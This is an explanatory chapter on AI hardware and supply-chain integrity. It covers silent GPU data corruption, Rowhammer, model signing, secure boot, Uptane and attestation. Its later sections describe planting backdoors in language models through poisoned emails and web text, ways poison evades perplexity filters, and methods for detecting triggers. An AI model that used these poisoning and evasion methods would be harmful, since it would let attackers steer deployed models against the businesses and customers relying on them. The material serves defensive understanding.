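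Faults in a processor's logic can do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most models run. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number, and those that flipped bits usually flipped more than one.

### Silent errors in training

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version ran on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

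Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) have since measured the error rate more systematically in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detector on the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs, which agrees with Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

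The same figures work out at roughly 500 FIT per GPU, about 50 times the ASIL D limit. That limit counts only failures that endanger someone, which a corrupted training step rarely does, so the comparison is unfair in that respect. But it suggests that such a GPU could not control a car's brakes without substantial extra protection.

The faults are also hard to reproduce. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they replayed the work that had exposed the defects, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Screening new hardware would not have been enough either, because 40 percent of the cases appeared around a year after installation, which the team attributes to ageing circuits. In one case, engineers started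 the same training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, jumped in six of the runs, each time at a different step, whereas a programming mistake would normally show up at the same step.

Most corruption does little harm. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 machines with known defects and on healthy ones. The loss was nearly identical, although the weights slowly drifted apart. They also fine-tuned an existing model on each machine and tested it on reading comprehension. The healthy machine's model answered 90.8 percent of the questions correctly, and most of the others scored about 90 percent. Corruption changed about 5 percent of the answers, while shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7 percent. But one model scored zero because its loss jumped too near the end of training for it to recover.

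A team that watches only the loss can miss hardware errors. Xia and colleagues injected errors into two small language models and found a reason. Errors in most parts of the model made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely moved the loss at first but caused the largest lasting deviation.

### Deliberate bit flips

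A random bit flip in memory does damage only if it hits an important bit, but an attacker can target one. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The researchers produced eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Eight random flips in that much memory would probably go unnoticed, but the researchers placed a model's weights in the vulnerable cells. Flipping a single top exponent bit then reduced an image classifier's accuracy by up to 80 percentage points.

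The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU as the model. Someone who can only send emails to the refund assistant can't do that, so the threat mainly concerns companies that share GPUs between customers. Checking a signature on the stored model would not help, since the bit flips after the model has been loaded.

Error-correcting memory helps because it repairs single bit flips. It is optional on the A6000, where it slows running models by up to 10 percent and reduces memory capacity by 6.25 percent. That seems a reasonable tradeoff on a shared machine. The error-correcting code was designed for noise, but it works against Rowhammer because the attacker, unlike the one who replaced Alice's checksum, can flip only the few cells that happen to be weak. The protection would fail if three of those cells were in the same 64 bits.

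### What carries over to AI hardware

Error-correcting memory, checksums and watchdogs need little adaptation for use in AI systems. A model's weights don't change while it answers requests, so a server can recheck their checksum at intervals, just as a brake controller rechecks its program. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to compare them with.

However, protecting memory does not solve the larger problem of defects in the circuits that calculate. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the number of memory errors that ECC reported and silent corruption, because the defects they studied were in those circuits. ECC can also miss memory errors, and Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit that it had not caught.

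Lockstep would cover the calculations, but it is far more expensive on accelerators than in a car. A second core adds little to the price of a brake controller, while a second set of 10,000 GPUs doubles the largest cost of the project. If the number of GPUs is fixed, duplicating the calculations makes training take longer instead. In *SPARe* (2026), which deals with training on 100,000 GPUs or more, training time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

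Training software already does some calculations twice, because it discards many intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. Comparing the two versions adds little work. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses these recomputed results and idle GPU time to run every operation twice, which slows training by 3 to 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs. Comparisons of this kind caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance.

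Checks that compare repeated calculations work only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same result each time. Two lockstep cores do so by design, but GPUs often add numbers in varying order, which changes how the sums are rounded. Zheng and colleagues kept the order constant throughout ByteDance's training software and measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 percent.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, can also be checked with fewer operations. To verify *C* = *AB*, the software adds up each row of *C* and compares the sums with *A* times the row sums of *B*. The two must agree because (*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**), where **1** is a column of ones. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes about 4*n*² operations, compared with 2*n*³ for the multiplication itself. When *n* = 4,096, the check adds about 0.05 percent to the number of operations.

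Ma and colleagues tried such checks and found them unreliable. Lei and colleagues found that rounding the results to bfloat16 creates differences that hide the real errors, which seems to explain the unreliability. They therefore compute the sums from the 32-bit values that the GPU holds before rounding. Without this change, errors had to be about ten thousand times larger before the check caught them as reliably.

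The whole system slowed production training by 0.86 percent, partly because it checked only a sample of the multiplications. In a separate test, it identified all eight faulty machines, while the manufacturer's diagnostics found two. The system is known to have missed one faulty GPU in production. If it missed no others, it caught 18 of 19 incidents, or about 95 percent. That is impressive for such a small slowdown, but below what ASIL D would require of a brake controller.

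Repeating a calculation on the same GPU misses errors that the GPU makes every time, a weakness that lockstep avoids. Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys, and their complete method slows training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. They assume faults are transient, so the same error will not occur twice, but every incident Lei and colleagues detected came from a permanent defect. Repetition still catches most of these defects because they cause errors only intermittently. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine that repeats the work of a different part of the cluster at each step, which is closer to what a second core does in a car.

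Engineers can undo a hardware error in training, unlike one in a moving car, by going back to the last saved state and removing the suspect machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes removing whole groups of eight machines from a job with 9,600 GPUs, although usually only one or two are faulty, because identifying the faulty ones takes longer. The refund assistant is more like the car, because a corrupted reply may already have triggered a payment by the time anyone discovers the error.

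### Wrong answers from working hardware

None of these mechanisms would stop the refund assistant from treating a joke as a request. Its weights match their checksum, and a second GPU running the same model would approve the same refund. The mechanisms compare the calculation with another copy of itself or with a rule of arithmetic, and neither contains information about what the customer meant.

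The software that runs the model can also cause silent errors. *Ekka* (2026) examines 90 of them from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. These were bugs, so the hardware correctly executed faulty instructions. Comparing two runs can expose a bug if it makes the results inconsistent. Lei and colleagues found one such bug, which made their training software write data to the wrong place in memory. The comparison can't detect a bug that produces the same wrong result every time.

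Car engineers have the same difficulty with ordinary software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a table of error-handling methods from ISO 26262, which recommends error-correcting codes at every safety level from A to D but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at D. A second parallel path helps against programming errors only if it runs different software.

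## Signing models and their updates

Checksums reveal a flipped bit in a brake controller's program, but they do not stop an attacker, who can replace them along with the program. Carmakers therefore sign their software, and some AI companies have begun to sign models.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, and changing one character of the file changes about half of them. Lapczynski (2021), in *Achieving a Root of Trust with Secure Boot*, says that it must be infeasible to find a file that gives a chosen hash, or two different files with the same hash. An ordinary checksum meets neither requirement, so an attacker can adjust a few bytes of a malicious program until its checksum matches the original program's.

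An attacker could still replace a stored hash. A digital signature prevents this by using a private key that only the signer holds and a public key that anyone may know. In the RSA method, the signer multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n* and chooses matching exponents *d* (private) and *e* (public). For a file with hash *h*, the signature is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can check that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*.

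With the toy primes 53 and 61, *n* is 3,233, and 17 and 413 are a matching *e* and *d*. If the hash is 2,790, the signature is 2,790^413 mod 3,233 = 65. A car that knows only *n* and *e* computes 65^17 mod 3,233, gets 2,790, and compares it with the hash of the program it received. To forge a signature, an attacker would need *d*, which is easy to work out from the two primes. Factoring 3,233 to find them takes seconds, but nobody can factor the numbers in real keys, which have more than 600 digits.

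The message authentication code that protected Alice's message to Bob uses the same secret key for creating and checking. If a whole fleet shared such a key, anyone who extracted it from one car could authenticate software for all the others. Digital signatures avoid this risk because each car stores only a public key, which can't be used to sign software. Some chips still use message authentication codes at start-up because they are faster, but these chips must keep the key in protected hardware.

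### Secure boot

The car also has to be sure that it has the right public key, since an attacker could swap that as well. It needs a root of trust, a part of the hardware that nobody can change and on which all later checks depend. On the Renesas car chip that Lapczynski describes, secure boot works as follows:

1. The processor starts with a program in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory fixes in the silicon.
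2. This program reads the carmaker's root public key from ordinary memory, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash that Renesas wrote into the chip during manufacturing.
3. It uses a certificate (a signed statement about a key) from the root key to check a second public key, the boot key.
4. It uses the boot key to check the signature on the next program, and then checks that the program matches the signed hash.
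5. If everything matches, the next program starts and checks the ones after it.

The designer decides what happens if a check fails. The chip can restart, stop there, continue without access to its cryptographic keys, or load a backup program that passes the check. The backup is especially useful after a failed update, since a car can't be driven safely if its brake controller won't start.

The first program has to be small and simple, because fixing a bug in it often means replacing the chip. Bugs in later programs can undermine the checks too. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (July 2026) describes flaws in U-Boot, a start-up program used in home routers, cameras and the management chips of servers. An attacker can trigger all six while U-Boot is reading a software image, before it checks the signature, and two could let the attacker run code.

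### Updating a car over the air

A carmaker that signed every update with a single key would lose control of its whole fleet if someone stole that key. Uptane, a framework for vehicle updates, divides the authority among several keys on two servers. Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, write that many in the industry consider it a de facto standard. (Where UN Regulation No. 156 applies, authorities also assess how the carmaker manages its updates.)

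Suppose a supplier finishes a new program for the brakes. It signs a description of the program, including its size and hash, and the carmaker places the program and description on a server called the Image repository. The car's main update unit sends a signed list of the car's installed software to a second server, the Director. The Director looks up the car in a database, chooses the updates it needs and signs instructions that describe them. The main unit checks the signatures from both servers and confirms that the two descriptions of the program agree. It then downloads the program, checks its hash against the signed one and passes the program to the brake controller, which checks it again and installs it once the car is in a safe state, such as parked.

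Each server has four signing roles. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests these numbers of keys for the Image repository:

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for all four roles | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each program | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the Targets lists belong together | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | 1 of 2 |

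The Director has to respond to cars automatically, so all of its keys except the Root key are online. Requiring more signatures from the Director would not help, because an intruder who took over the server would have all of those keys. The carmaker can keep the Image repository's Root and Targets keys offline, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit box.

An intruder who steals the Director's online keys can make a car install genuine programs that don't work together. The main unit would still reject a malicious program, because the program's hash is not in the Image repository's Targets list. To get past this check, the intruder would also have to forge the list, which requires keys that are not on either server. Once the carmaker notices the theft, it uses the Root keys to revoke the stolen ones.

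The protection is weaker for small control units that check only the Director's signature. They rely on the main unit for everything else and cannot replace a revoked key over the air, so Uptane recommends updating cars with these units by hand, for instance at a dealership.

After release 8 of the brake software closes a security hole in release 7, release 7 still has a valid signature, and an attacker may try to reinstall it. Uptane uses two counters to prevent this. The first is a version number on the signed lists, which lets a car reject an old list that someone replays. An intruder at the Director can get around this by signing a new list that names the old program. The second counter belongs to the program, and the car rejects any program whose counter is lower than the installed one's. This counter is also signed with the Image repository's offline keys, so the intruder cannot raise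 it for the old program.

The second counter also makes it harder for the carmaker to return to an earlier release. If a car brakes worse with release 8 than with release 7, the carmaker has to retrieve its offline keys and sign release 7 again with a higher counter. It could avoid this by never raising the counter, but then an intruder could reinstall old releases just as easily as the carmaker could.

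An attacker can also withhold updates by repeatedly sending the car an old list. Uptane limits this by making lists expire, typically after a day for the Director's and a year for Root's, so the car also needs a secure clock.

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) searched the protocol for weaknesses. According to Hagen and colleagues, the analysis found all five known weaknesses and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. Another team ran attacks against a working implementation and found that attackers could withhold updates when developers left out the expiry checks. Several keys with separate roles are still much better than one, but the carmaker has to implement every check.

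### Signing a model

A language model is stored as a folder that contains its weights and, usually, a configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing such folders.

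To sign the refund assistant's model, the AI company hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model does not change. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature, hashes each file again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If someone has altered even a single weight, one hash will differ and the server can refuse to load the model. Signing the files together also prevents an attacker from combining the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another.

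Verifying a large AI model before it runs takes longer than verifying the software in a car. A brake controller has to start within a fraction of a second. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that takes up 131 gigabytes, and hashing it at one gigabyte per second would take more than two minutes. That delay is acceptable for a server that loads a model once and then runs it for weeks.

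The company can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that saves developers from having to protect a key for years. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore relies on the login systems developers already use. The developer logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the model, and the service records the signing in a public log. Anyone checking the signature specifies which account they expect it to come from. To forge a signature, an attacker therefore needs access to the developer's account rather than a key. The forged signature would appear in the log, but someone would have to check the log to notice it.

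Model signing protects less against the theft of a key or account than Uptane does, because a valid signature from one key or account is enough, without confirmation from a second server. The format also does not require a release counter or an expiry date, so if the AI company releases a corrected model because customers could trick the old one, the old one still passes verification. A server operator who wants rollback protection has to keep a separate record of the oldest acceptable release.

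The root of trust is also weaker. NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from the same web address that serves its catalogue, so an intruder who controlled that address could supply a malicious model with a matching certificate. Users can reduce this risk by getting the certificate once and keeping it, which is roughly what a carmaker does when it has a key's hash written into a chip.

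Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. Google's Kaggle has tried signing models automatically when their authors upload them, but OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes this as an experiment with a prototype. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing software an alpha version in October 2025. Model signing works, but car manufacturers are well ahead in making signature checks routine.

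### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can give an attacker control of the computer. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, traditionally saves them in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a model file that runs operating-system commands when it is loaded, for example to install malware. Newer versions of PyTorch block most such calls by default.

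The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. A file contains a table with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loading software copies into memory without running any code from the file. However, some models with an unusual structure come with their own Python code, and a user who allows that code to run faces the same risk, whatever the format of the weights.

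Model hubs use scanners to find dangerous files because they host too many models to inspect by hand. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, has about 1.7 million models, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans for malware, suspicious pickle files and leaked secrets such as passwords, and also uses scanners from two security companies.

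Signing does not replace scanning, because an attacker can sign a malicious pickle file under their own name. But users should check the signature first, because hashing a file only reads its bytes, whereas loading it interprets them. The U-Boot flaws show what can go wrong when software interprets a file before verifying it.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can include the training datasets, the software libraries and any earlier model the developer built on. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub post by ralphbean, distinguishes a bill of materials from a signature, which shows who released the files, and from a provenance record, which describes how they were built.

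Such a list helps when a problem emerges later. If researchers discover a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only after a chosen trigger) in a popular free model, the AI company can search its bills of materials to check whether the refund assistant is based on that model.

The list's reliability depends on the company that writes it. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The AI company can sign its list, but a signed list may still omit a dataset, and nobody can check it by extracting the complete list of training data from the weights.

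### Proving what a server is running

The shop rents its model, so it cannot hash the files on the AI company's server. Remote attestation lets the server prove which software and model it has loaded. It relies on a chip with a private key that the server's own software cannot read.

The chip has a register that starts at a fixed value whenever the server restarts. Before each program runs, the server computes the program's hash *h*, and the chip replaces the register's value *r* with *H*(*r* ‖ *h*), the hash of the two values joined together. The last program to load can add the hash of the model's weights in the same way. The final value therefore depends on all the items the server loaded and the order in which it loaded them. Malicious software that starts later can add to the register, but it cannot restore the value that an uncompromised server would have.

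To check which software and model a server is running, a customer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value. Because the signature covers a new random number each time, the server can't reuse an old answer. The customer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, then compares the register's value with the one expected for the approved software and model. An AI company can publish the hash of its weights for this comparison without revealing the weights.

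Secure boot stops unapproved software from running, while attestation only reports what is running and leaves the decision to the customer. Uptane uses a simpler form of reporting in which each control unit signs the hash of its installed program. Uptane acknowledges that an attacker who controls the unit's keys can sign false reports. A separate chip makes this much harder, although the server's owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

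Customers of most language-model services cannot currently verify which model version produced a reply. The encrypted connection confirms that the customer has reached the AI company's server, and the reply may include the model's name, but that name is only text that the server filled in. Sharif reports that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. Sharif is proposing such a system, so has a reason to stress the gap.

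The shop could still look for changes by sending the assistant the same 200 old emails every week and comparing its decisions with the known correct ones. If the assistant approves 60 refunds one week and 90 the next, something has probably changed. Small differences can occur without any change to the model, since it picks words partly by chance, and a changed model may still give similar results.

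### A backdoored model that passes every check

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the manifest, and matching hashes prove that the files are the ones the manifest lists, but neither is evidence that the model behaves well.

Suppose an attacker sends the shop hundreds of emails over several months, each containing the phrase "as agreed in spring", and an accomplice on the shop's staff approves the refunds. The AI company fine-tunes the refund assistant on this correspondence. The model learns to approve any request that contains the phrase and otherwise behaves normally. The company tests it on ordinary emails, finds nothing wrong and signs the model.

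| Check | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and hashes | Pass | The AI company released exactly these files |
| Release counter | Pass | This is the newest release |
| Malware scan | Pass | The weights file contains only numbers |
| Bill of materials | Pass | The company trained the model on the shop's correspondence, as stated |
| Remote attestation | Pass | The server is running these weights |

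All five results are correct, but the next customer who writes "as agreed in spring" still receives 500 euros that the shop does not owe. The checks compare the running model with the one the company released, which already contained the backdoor. Only tests of the model's behaviour or a closer look at the training data could have revealed it, and tests are unlikely to include that phrase by accident.

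Car software can also be signed and still be harmful. Uptane excludes malware inside a trusted package from the threats it addresses. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A signature check would not have caught this software, because the manufacturer had put it there.

Signing still helps once someone discovers the backdoor. The hashes identify every server that runs the model, and the bill of materials points to other models trained on the same emails.

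### What changes behaviour outside the signed files

Even a good model can behave badly because of something the signature does not cover, such as its system prompt. The refund assistant receives these standing instructions with every email, and they might tell it to refund only orders that arrived damaged. If someone changes this to "refund any customer who complains", the assistant will give away money even though every weight still matches its hash.

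An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model without altering the original file, so a server that checks only the original file would miss a malicious adapter. In the common LoRA method, the software replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* at 4,096 × 16 and *A* at 16 × 4,096, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many, and can still change every number in *W*.

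The assistant may also look up the shop's refund policy before it answers. Anyone who can edit that document can change the assistant's decisions without modifying the model or the prompt.

Carmakers handle a similar problem by sending settings, such as engine parameters, through the same signed updates as programs. The shop and the AI company could do the same for most of the assistant. The AI company would sign the weights and any adapters, the shop would sign the prompt and the refund policy, and the server would load only a combination that both had tested. Uptane already supports a similar arrangement, in which each supplier signs its own programs and the carmaker decides which ones go together.

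Customers' emails cannot go through such a process, because the assistant has to read new ones from strangers all day.

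## Protecting training data and personal data

The AI company can at least inspect the shop's old emails before training on them. It has good reason to, because those emails and the staff's replies largely determine which refunds the assistant will approve.

### Training data as a specification

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, so a reviewer can read a line such as "refund if the parcel is more than 14 days late" and object to it. The refund assistant has no such line because it learns from past staff decisions. If staff usually paid after ten days, the assistant learns to do the same, whatever the official policy was.

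Ullrich and colleagues describe this as a shift from explicit to implicit assumptions. The training data and the model's architecture contain assumptions about how the system should behave, and the test data contains assumptions about where people will use it. If all the old emails date from before the shop sold furniture, the assistant may respond as if customers can post any purchase back. That assumption isn't written in any file, so a reviewer has to notice that emails about sofas are missing.

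### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on data, which divides the life of a dataset into safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Collecting and labelling the data fall roughly under implementation. In the safety analysis, engineers look for gaps in the data that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and they must be able to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement.

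*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through the example of a camera system that has to recognise traffic signs. The vehicle's safety analysis requires the system to detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and to estimate its position to within 1.2 metres. False detections also matter, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The engineers translate these needs into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for damaged or partly hidden signs. From that they derive five requirements for the data.

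| Data requirement | How the team dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera | It used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on British roads | It collected the images in Germany and removed signs that Britain does not use |
| The box drawn around each sign contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | It trained the labellers and checked a random sample of their work |
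| Every sign in the British regulations has equally many images | It merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed limits |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | It added artificial fog, rain and glare to existing images |

The requirements are specific enough to show where the data fall short. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, and merging the wildlife warnings changes the fourth requirement rather than meeting it. The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 cases to cover, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, but the artificial images still have to fill a large part of the gap.

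People who took no part in the development assemble a separate dataset for verification, because developers who overlooked a condition when collecting the training images would probably overlook it again in the test. The verifiers added cases that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model's score stayed above 0.90 until the artificial haze reached half of full strength.

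Training data still need maintenance after the car is on the road. Skoglund and colleagues point out that the training data for their battery model are valid only for the conditions in which they were collected, so the car has to keep checking that those conditions hold. The refund assistant's data can become outdated overnight, because a new refund policy makes thousands of previously correct replies wrong as examples.

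All these steps address accidental gaps and errors. Suppose the labelling team checks 300 of the 52,000 images at random. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, but if an attacker has tampered with only 50 images, the chance of missing all of them is about 75 percent.

The example also has a gap that an attacker could use. To save time, the team starts from the weights of a model built for an autonomous truck, but the five requirements do not cover the other images that model was trained on.

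### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models learn mostly from text that strangers wrote on the web. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text to plant a backdoor, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

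The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. It also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the amount of clean text. It ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

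Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless and would make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ) for a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives the probabilities *p*ᵢ. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text.

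The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The models produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

The fine-tuning result matters more to the shop. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data had 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. If this holds for the refund assistant, adding more genuine emails to the training data would do little to protect the shop against planted ones.

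The study is limited because it tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and commercial models are probably much larger. The team also did not give its pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any documents into the training data, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

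### Later experiments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They tested this by inserting text into stored copies of pages rather than posting anything. About 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13 percent, which is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one large open dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot for a person but not for a network of bots.

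Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could cause more harmful behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining text of three models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training and made the finished agents run a command that an attacker had chosen. It worked more often in larger models. However, most of the experiments used far more than 250 poisoned documents, and the backdoor seldom worked at the lowest dose.

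Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison. Their planted comments favoured one brand over another, such as one aircraft maker over its rival, and fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models than from smaller ones. The two results may be compatible, because clean training gives a model many chances to unlearn a general bias but none to unlearn its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed. So 250 is unlikely to be a universal number, but developers should not count on size to protect a model.

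### An intact dataset that was poisoned at its source

Car manufacturers protect recorded data the same way they protect other important files. This works well against tampering after the data is collected.

| Control | Tampering after collection | Poison already in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | No longer match | Match, because nobody changed the files |
| Access logs | Show who changed a file | Show only the people who were supposed to collect the data |
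| Provenance records (where each item came from, and when) | Reveal items with no recorded origin | Give the true origin of the poisoned item |
| Supplier checks | Make tampering by a supplier's staff less likely | Cover the supplier, but not the strangers whose text it collects |

The planted emails from the previous section contained the phrase "as agreed in spring" from the start, so their checksums would match. The customers' accounts were real and the accomplice on the staff was entitled to approve refunds, so an accurate log of all this looks like a log of normal business.

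Checksums help against one attack on web data. Some datasets consist only of a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. Graf and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers could buy lapsed addresses on such a list and put new content there. If the list included a checksum for each page, the developer would notice the change. However, the check would also reject pages whose owners had only corrected a spelling mistake.

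Provenance records are more useful after an attack than before it. Once the shop finds one planted email, it can look for others from the same sender or approved by the same employee. Without the records, it would have to search for a phrase it may not know.

Supplier checks have to cover free datasets, which AI developers routinely download. A carmaker would not accept brake parts from an unknown donor. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes a 2026 attack that exploits developers' wish to score well on public tests. The attacker offers poisoned training data that is supposed to raise the score.

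### Filtering

Filters check the content itself, so in principle they can detect poisoned data from any source. Many flag unusual text. A perplexity filter, for example, would probably catch the gibberish documents in Souly's experiments.

More careful attackers can evade perplexity filters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a filter allowed to discard at most 5 percent of the clean examples caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. Discarding 5 percent of all examples at random would have caught more. The filter failed because the poisoned examples were more fluent than the clean ones. In a dataset of short social media posts, the median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned text and 233 for the genuine text.

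Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish and similar attacks but preserves about two thirds of planted false claims. False claims often survive because their harm is in their meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps.

For the refund assistant, the AI company can do better by checking the decisions instead of the wording. It can ask the shop for the order record behind every refund in the old correspondence and leave out refunds that the policy did not allow. This would remove most of the planted examples even if nobody noticed the phrase, unless the accomplice had also falsified the order records. Most web text cannot be checked this way, because there is no equivalent of an order record for a stranger's opinion.

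### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary tests do little to reveal that a model has been poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks. Specialised detectors instead search for the trigger that activates the poisoned behaviour, or monitor for its effects.

*ToxScreen* tests four methods of searching for backdoor triggers on about 800 models with known backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One method tries out candidate phrases and ranks them by how often they cause the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The other three construct a phrase step by step, using the model's internal calculations. They never found the trigger and instead produced phrases that would jailbreak almost any model. The first method's success is encouraging, but it can find only a trigger that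 is among its candidates, and an attacker can choose any phrase in any language.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) calls for the same caution. Its detector tried a set of phrases on six adapters. No phrase had an effect in more than 2 percent of attempts on a clean adapter, while the most effective phrase worked every time on the most heavily poisoned ones. Six adapters are too few for a reliable error rate, and the phrases tested included the real trigger. More usefully, the heavily poisoned adapters also reacted to several other phrases, so a tester who tried "as agreed in summer" might come close enough to the trigger to notice a reaction.

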